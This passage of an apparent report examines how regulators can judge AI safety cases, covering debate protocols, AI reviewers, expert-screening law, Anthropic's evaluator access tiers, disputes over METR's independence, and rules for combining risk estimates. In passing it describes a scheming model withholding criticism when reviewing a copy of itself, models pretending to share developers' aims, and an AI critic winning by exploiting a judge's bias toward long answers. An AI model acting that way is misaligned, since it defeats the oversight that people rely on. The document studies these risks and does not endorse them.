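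An honest developer can also lose, because a stubborn critic can give each of 100 true sub-claims a probability of 99 percent. The developer then has to convince a human judge that at least one of those numbers should have been 100, and few judges can tell 99 percent from 100. So the method accepts a correct argument only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't change the conclusion much. A safety case that depends on every one of its sub-claims isn't stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it's right to be suspicious of such arguments when each step relies on imprecise human judgement. But developers would have to write different safety cases, with overlapping safeguards and more than one source of evidence for each claim.

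The method itself has needed checking. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The critic can either show that the division is too fragile, in which case the developer loses, or choose a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated to favour the ones that matter most. Honesty is then the best strategy on every question, whereas the older method guaranteed this only on average. Suppose an argument has three levels, each claim rests on 99 papers, and the developer always says that two-thirds of them support it. The bottom level has 970,299 pieces. If the top claim is false, each random path down has at least a one in 64 chance of ending at a false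 piece, so about 190 paths would find one with 95 percent probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask human judges for verdicts.

### AI systems as reviewers

A regulator that can't choose between the engineer and the statistician might ask an AI model to review the safety case. Whether that ends the dispute depends mostly on what the model finds.

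Suppose the AI reviewer reports that the sensor's calibration certificate expired in March. The engineer and the statistician can both check the certificate, whether or not they trust the AI. Even a reviewer that is usually wrong can be useful if people can check its objections quickly. For example, if it raises 400 objections that each take half an hour to check, and one in 20 is real, the regulator finds 20 flaws in 200 hours.

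If the AI reviewer finds nothing, there is no certificate to check, and the value of the result depends entirely on how often the reviewer misses flaws. Suppose the regulator thought the case had a 30 percent chance of being flawed, and the reviewer never raises false alarms. A clean review lowers that chance to 4 percent if the reviewer misses a tenth of flawed cases, but only to 18 percent if it misses half. The company and its critics will then have another competence dispute, this time about the AI. Planted flaws can help to measure the miss rate, with the same limitations as for human assessors.

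The AI reviewer may also miss the same problems as the system under review, particularly if the same company trained both. If a model leaves chlorine by-products out of a safety case because its training didn't cover them, it will also miss them when it reviews one. If the case concerns whether a model is scheming, a copy of that model is an especially poor reviewer, because a scheming copy would have a reason to withhold criticism. Criticism from a model with the same training can still be useful. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote the solutions and criticised them, and the criticism still kept the judge reliable.

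Persuasion is a harder problem. When Kenton and colleagues first ran their experiment without limiting the length of the criticisms, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining complicated points properly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters argue more persuasively for positions they believe, which helps only if those beliefs are true. Nobody could check whether they were, because the study used subjective questions.

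Using several AI reviewers doesn't automatically solve this either. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI judges discuss a debate, outnumbered judges gave up their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, which is a good reason to use reviewers from several companies.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

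All these methods assume that checking an argument is easier than producing one. This is obviously true for some claims. The water company may have spent a month on its 500 sensor trials, but the regulator can read the log in an afternoon.

Other claims are easy to make but hard to check. The company can write in a few seconds that the model's doses can harm people only by putting too much or too little chlorine in the water. To check this, somebody has to look for every other way a dose could harm someone. In general, people can check that something exists by looking at an example, but to check that it doesn't exist they have to search everywhere it might be. AI safety cases rely heavily on claims that something doesn't exist, such as a hidden aim, a way round the controls or a hazard missing from the list.

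In a debate, the critic does this search, which helps only if the critic is good at it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The advantage may also shrink as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions experiments by Engels and colleagues in which debate did better than other oversight methods at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger.

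Even when a critic finds the flaw, the judge may not recognise it. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the truth. It learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent and hard to change. Better judges can have the same difficulty. Scholze and Stix named the corollary where they thought Mochizuki's proof failed, but someone without years of training in number theory still can't tell whether they were right.

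## Deciding who judges when the disagreement remains

A regulator that can't tell whether the engineer or the statistician is right about the chlorine model still has to grant or refuse the permit. A good procedure for deciding gives results that depend at least partly on the evidence, under rules that both sides could accept before they know who will win. A coin toss is impartial, and both sides might agree to it, but it is as likely to approve a dangerous plant as a safe one. The losing side will probably still believe the decision was wrong, so it needs some other reason to respect the decision.

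### How American courts screen experts

Courts have been working on this problem for a century. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted the jury to hear about a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The judge refused, and in 1923 the appeals court agreed because the method had not gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

Many American courts later adopted this general acceptance test. It lets experts judge other experts, so a judge doesn't have to understand the science, but someone still has to decide which field counts. People who give lie-detector tests for a living tend to trust the results more than psychologists do. Machine-learning researchers might likewise accept a set of AI tests that safety engineers reject, and the general acceptance test wouldn't help a judge choose which group to ask.

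In 1993, the Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts with its decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two boys had been born with serious limb defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. Published studies of patients had found no link. The families' experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and a new analysis of the published data, and the lower courts had excluded their testimony. The Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. It suggested asking whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

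The appeals court then excluded the families' experts again. Judge Alex Kozinski complained that judges now had to resolve disputes between respected scientists about matters within the scientists' own expertise.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to engineers and other experts who rely on experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan and a passenger had died. An engineer who had examined the tyre by eye and touch blamed a defect, because he found fewer than two of the four signs of misuse he looked for. The court accepted that experience can support an expert's conclusion, but upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this engineer's testimony. Under the same approach, the control engineer would have to explain how 20 years of running treatment plants supports the claim about the sensor.

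Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, now contains these requirements. Since December 2023 it has stated explicitly that whoever calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets them, so if the judge can't decide either way, the jury doesn't hear the expert.

The legal scholar Scott Brewer objected in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that judges without scientific training can't apply such a test with understanding. A judge who asks how often a method goes wrong may get different answers from the two experts, and would need their expertise to know which to believe. Credentials don't help when both have good ones, and a confident manner is a poor guide to the truth. The judge may still pick the right expert by luck, but Brewer considers such a choice arbitrary and thinks courts owe people better reasons for their decisions.

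Some evidence supports his view of judges. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges. Most supported the role that Daubert gave them, but only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability or error rates.

Daubert requires judges only to keep out bad methods, which is easier than deciding which expert is right. A judge can see, for example, that an engineer has never compared past verdicts with what happened afterwards. But the statistician and a well-prepared engineer would probably both pass the screening, and somebody without their training would still have to choose between them.

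Brewer proposes giving the decision to people with both legal authority and scientific training. Such people would be hard to find for AI safety cases. They would also have trained in a particular field, so the losing side could say that their appointment had decided the case.

### Anthropic chooses its evaluators

Developers still choose most of the people who assess frontier AI models. In late September 2026, the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord did not settle who would pay these evaluators or how much they would see.

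In October, Anthropic published its own requirements for evaluators. It wants them to have expertise in frontier models, including how tests of them can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the other requirements as financial and operational independence, access that extends to how Anthropic trains its models and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish.

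The scheme has three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. At the top level, which only METR has so far, they also have access much like an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

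Anthropic's requirements cover both competence and independence, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. Clubic reports that new evaluators start with less access while Anthropic checks whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. Anthropic is well placed to judge this because it knows its models better than anyone. But a company that is confident in its safety case tends to think less of people who object to it, as the water company did.

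Accenture, the first evaluator that Anthropic named, does not seem to meet the requirement of financial independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic has been candid that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments and that neither arrangement exists yet, but Accenture still depends on its relationship with Anthropic.

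Evaluators that take no money may still fear losing access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators by the 8th. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

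A developer can also limit what evaluators find by giving them very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, test its Astra model for five business days before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

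### The dispute over METR's independence

Most of the public criticism has targeted METR, which takes no payment. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its employees have strong social ties to people at the companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR also had only about 35 employees to check a company with thousands. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that governments place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't send its examiners away.

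Other critics have examined METR's funding. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers a claim by the blogger Kevin Bass that METR ultimately depends on Anthropic shares that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave to charity. Protos did not check the claim, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the charities in Bass's account, says the shares did not literally go there. SE Gyges traces $10 million that METR received through a RAND Corporation programme back to Coefficient Giving, but admits having no proof that anyone intended it for METR.

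Some criticism is about METR's social circle. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objects that METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate of Anthropic's chief executive, and that it has links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety research. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

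METR is funded mainly by donations and can't accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, and has admitted that its access to the companies "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. In August, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR could therefore survive financially if a developer turned against it, but it would lose the access that makes its work possible.

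These rules address the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but they don't deal with friendship or a shared outlook. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the problem is structural, because billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading full details of its staff's conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry. Plenty of reasonable people would have less trust in an assessment produced that way, so METR may fail its own test even if no friendship has changed a finding.

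None of this shows that METR is wrong, and it did contradict Anthropic's public report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But both organizations were founded by people who worry about dangerous acceleration, so this disagreement is weaker evidence that METR doesn't share Anthropic's assumptions.

Robin Bloomfield, the safety engineer who helped develop Assurance 2.0, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. If that's right, a strict independence rule would exclude many of the most competent assessors. A relying party could instead treat METR like the designer who owns shares in the water company, and give more weight to its criticism than to its reassurance.

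### Rules in California, Washington and Brussels

Governments have begun to write criteria of their own:

| Scheme | Who sets the criteria | What an assessor has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's access levels | Anthropic | Competence and independence |
| California's AB 1405 | The state legislature | Registration and independence |
| California's SB 813 | A state agency | Competence |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The federal government | Whatever the licence requires |
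| EU code of practice | Experts convened by the European Commission | Competence and independence |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both state laws on 9 September 2026. Mondaq explains that from January 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register with the state before carrying out any audit that an AI company needs to comply with California law. Auditors may not have financial, employment or other interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not check their own earlier work. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the past 12 months.

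AB 1405 does much less about competence. Auditors have to list any relevant certifications and describe their procedures, but a relying party can't learn from such a register whether an auditor could find a flaw in a safety case. An engineer who left a developer thirteen months ago might meet the 12-month rule and still have close friends there. AB 1405 also covers only audits for compliance with state law, so a voluntary review such as METR's may fall outside it.

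SB 813 requires auditors who apply to become "independent verification organizations" to demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the methods for doing so. The state's Government Operations Agency has to publish the criteria by May 2027. It could ask applicants for CVs, but asking them to find flaws planted in safety cases would provide much better evidence of their expertise.

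Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. But if someone sues over harm an AI model caused, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge or jury may have to decide how much a technical audit proves, and Brewer's objection applies again.

On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some of the deadlines. It also required the agency to work with national experts and recommend to him by 16 November whether to place verification organisations inside frontier developers and have them check the developers' risk assessments. The experts were also to consider whether to set standards for an adequate audit, which matters more to a competence dispute than where the auditors are based.

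*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published in the same month, discusses how California should implement an earlier law on frontier AI. That law lets developers design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify the developers' claims. The report calls for a stronger field of evaluators. Its contributors illustrate Bloomfield's point about careers. By the time it came out, one writer worked at Anthropic, another worked for an evaluator, and one adviser worked at OpenAI.

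The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create federally licensed verification organisations. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, from opposite parties, introduced it in July. Fathom, the non-profit that proposed this kind of licensing in 2025, helped draft the language, and OpenAI supports the provision. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, thinks that without government oversight, evaluators could start to approve everything to keep their customers.

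Licensing alone may not stop developers from looking for the most lenient assessor if they still choose and pay the assessor themselves. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Sellers could do this even though the American government officially recognised the main rating agencies.

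The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an outside assessor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say it specifies when developers need an independent assessment, whereas NPR reports that the EU only recommends one. The accounts differ largely because signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign commit to using qualified external evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Under the code, evaluators should know the risk in question, have experience testing models and protect confidential information. But the developer selects them, and one exception applies when it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, which could easily happen while there are so few.

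### Who has to prove what

Even well-chosen assessors may disagree, and the decision can then depend on who has to prove what. Suppose the regulator has heard everyone and is 80 percent sure that the chlorine model's safety case is sound. The company wins if critics have to show that the case is probably unsound, but loses if it has to show that the case is almost certainly sound.

How sure the regulator should be before approving a safety case depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If approving an unsound case would do 50 times as much harm as refusing a sound one, the regulator should approve only when the probability that the case is sound exceeds 50/51, or about 98 percent. If the probability is between 50 and 98 percent, the regulator would refuse the case under this standard but approve it under one that required only that the case be more likely sound than not.

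Safety cases traditionally put the burden on the developer, which has the information and profits from the release. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would apparently reverse this when the government wants to stop a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explains the aim in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi). The Commerce Department could use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. The government would presumably have to persuade the judge, so an even split between experts would favour release.

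Putting the burden on the developer also has a drawback. If any expert's objection can prevent a release, a critic who objects to everything can block every release. The regulator can limit this by asking critics to identify the step or evidence they doubt, and by applying the idea behind Rule 702 to both sides. The company would have to show that the engineer is probably competent to judge the sensor, and the critics would have to show the same about the statistician.

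### Two panels instead of one

When two sides, such as engineers and statisticians, reject each other's criteria of competence, the regulator can appoint two panels, one meeting each side's criteria, and have them judge the case separately. If both panels reach the same verdict, the regulator doesn't have to choose between the criteria to decide this case.

Suppose each panel approves 90 percent of sound cases and 20 percent of unsound ones, and that the panels make mistakes independently. If the regulator requires both to approve, 81 percent of sound cases pass and only 4 percent of unsound ones. If approval from either is enough, 99 percent of sound cases pass, but so do 36 percent of unsound ones. The benefit of a second panel shrinks if the panels tend to make the same mistakes.

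A common and cheaper alternative to two panels is for each side to name one assessor and for those two to pick a third. But each side will name someone likely to agree with it, so the third assessor usually decides alone. If two panels write separate reports, everyone can at least see where their verdicts differ. The regulator still needs a rule for split verdicts, and requiring both panels to approve is another way to put the burden of proof on the developer.

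Paired panels would also need equal access to the evidence. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signatories also want companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Developers may resist because each additional group could leak information.

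### Averaging two estimates of risk

If the panels give probabilities instead of verdicts, the regulator can combine them into a single number, but the result depends on how it does so. Suppose the permit allows at most a 1 percent risk of serious harm. The engineer puts the risk at 0.1 percent and the statistician puts it at 5 percent. The ordinary average is:

(0.1% + 5%) / 2 = 2.55%

The regulator refuses the permit. It could instead convert both estimates to odds, take their geometric mean (the square root of their product), and convert the result back into a probability:

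√( (0.001/0.999) × (0.05/0.95) ) = 0.00726, which is a probability of about 0.7%

Now the company gets its permit, although neither assessor has changed an estimate.

Both rules have a reasonable justification. The ordinary average is right if the regulator thinks one of the two estimates is correct but has no idea which. The risk then has a 50 percent chance of being 5 percent, and that possibility accounts for nearly all the danger.

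The geometric mean of odds fits Bayes' rule better than the ordinary average does. Suppose a warning sign appears that is five times as likely if the plant is going to cause serious harm as if it isn't. If both assessors update their estimates and the regulator then takes the ordinary average, the result is 10.7 percent. If the regulator averages first and then updates, the result is 11.6 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.5 percent in either order.

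A developer could exploit a weakness in the geometric mean. Suppose the assessors divide the same risks into two kinds of harm that can't both happen, overdoses and everything else. The engineer gives each kind 0.05 percent, while the statistician gives overdoses 4.9 percent and everything else 0.1 percent. Combining the estimates for each kind separately and adding the results gives about 0.58 percent instead of 0.72, so the company can make the plant look safer just by having the risks listed separately. With the ordinary average, the total stays at 2.55 percent however the risks are divided.

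The two rules also give power to different assessors. Under the ordinary average, an assessor who says anything above 2 percent can block the permit, whatever the other one says. Under the geometric mean, the assessor with the lower estimate has unusual influence. If the engineer had said 0.001 percent instead of 0.1, the ordinary average would have fallen only from 2.55 to 2.50 percent, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 0.72 to 0.07 percent. Hardly anyone could tell from experience which of the engineer's two figures was closer to the truth.

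Giving the better assessor more weight reopens the dispute over who is competent. The company passes if the statistician gets less than about 18 percent of the weight under the ordinary average, or less than about 58 percent under the geometric mean. People who know the estimates can tell which rule and weights suit them, so the regulator should fix both before anyone knows the estimates. For a catastrophic risk, the ordinary average is probably safer, because one overconfident assessor can't pull the combined estimate close to zero. The regulator should also publish the separate estimates, since an average of 2.55 percent could equally come from two assessors who nearly agree.

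### Judges people accept and judges who are right

A relying party wants assessors who are usually right, but it also needs a decision people will accept, and these goals can conflict. Suppose ten of every 100 safety cases are unsound. A team of insiders with friends at the developer would approve one of the ten, while a public panel with less knowledge but no ties to the developer would approve three. On these figures, the insiders protect people better, even if using them looks bad.

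But nobody outside can see these figures. If friendship made the insiders approve four of the ten, the public would see the same confident reports. Rules on independence therefore exist partly to protect people who can't measure accuracy. The more a regulator learns about how often assessors miss planted flaws, the less it needs this protection, and the more readily it can accept a competent assessor whose friendships raise doubts about their independence.

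Legitimacy also matters apart from accuracy. The 1 percent limit is a judgement about how much danger people should have to accept, and neither the engineer nor the statistician has a special claim to make that judgement for the households that drink the water. An elected government has a better claim than a company or an evaluator the company picked.

But making assessments compulsory can make them worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan worries about companies testing voluntarily for show, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent this. Both views are plausible, and the outcome probably depends on whether the law specifies what assessors must be able to find or only requires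 the developer to have a report.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest a model from the 19th century. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded a boiler inspection association that grew into the inspection organisation TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie contrast it with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of its fraud. An inspector that serves many members depends less on any one of them. But boilers exploded often enough for everyone to learn which inspections worked, an advantage that AI assessors lack.

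A pooled fund could at least take the choice of assessor away from the developer. Suppose ten assessors have passed a test of finding planted flaws, and two of them are much more lenient than the rest. A developer that knows the assessors can hire one of those two every time. If a public body instead picks the assessor by lot and pays from the fund, the chance of getting a lenient one is 20 percent. The lot would decide only which tested assessor examines the evidence, which is much easier to defend than deciding the permit itself at random.
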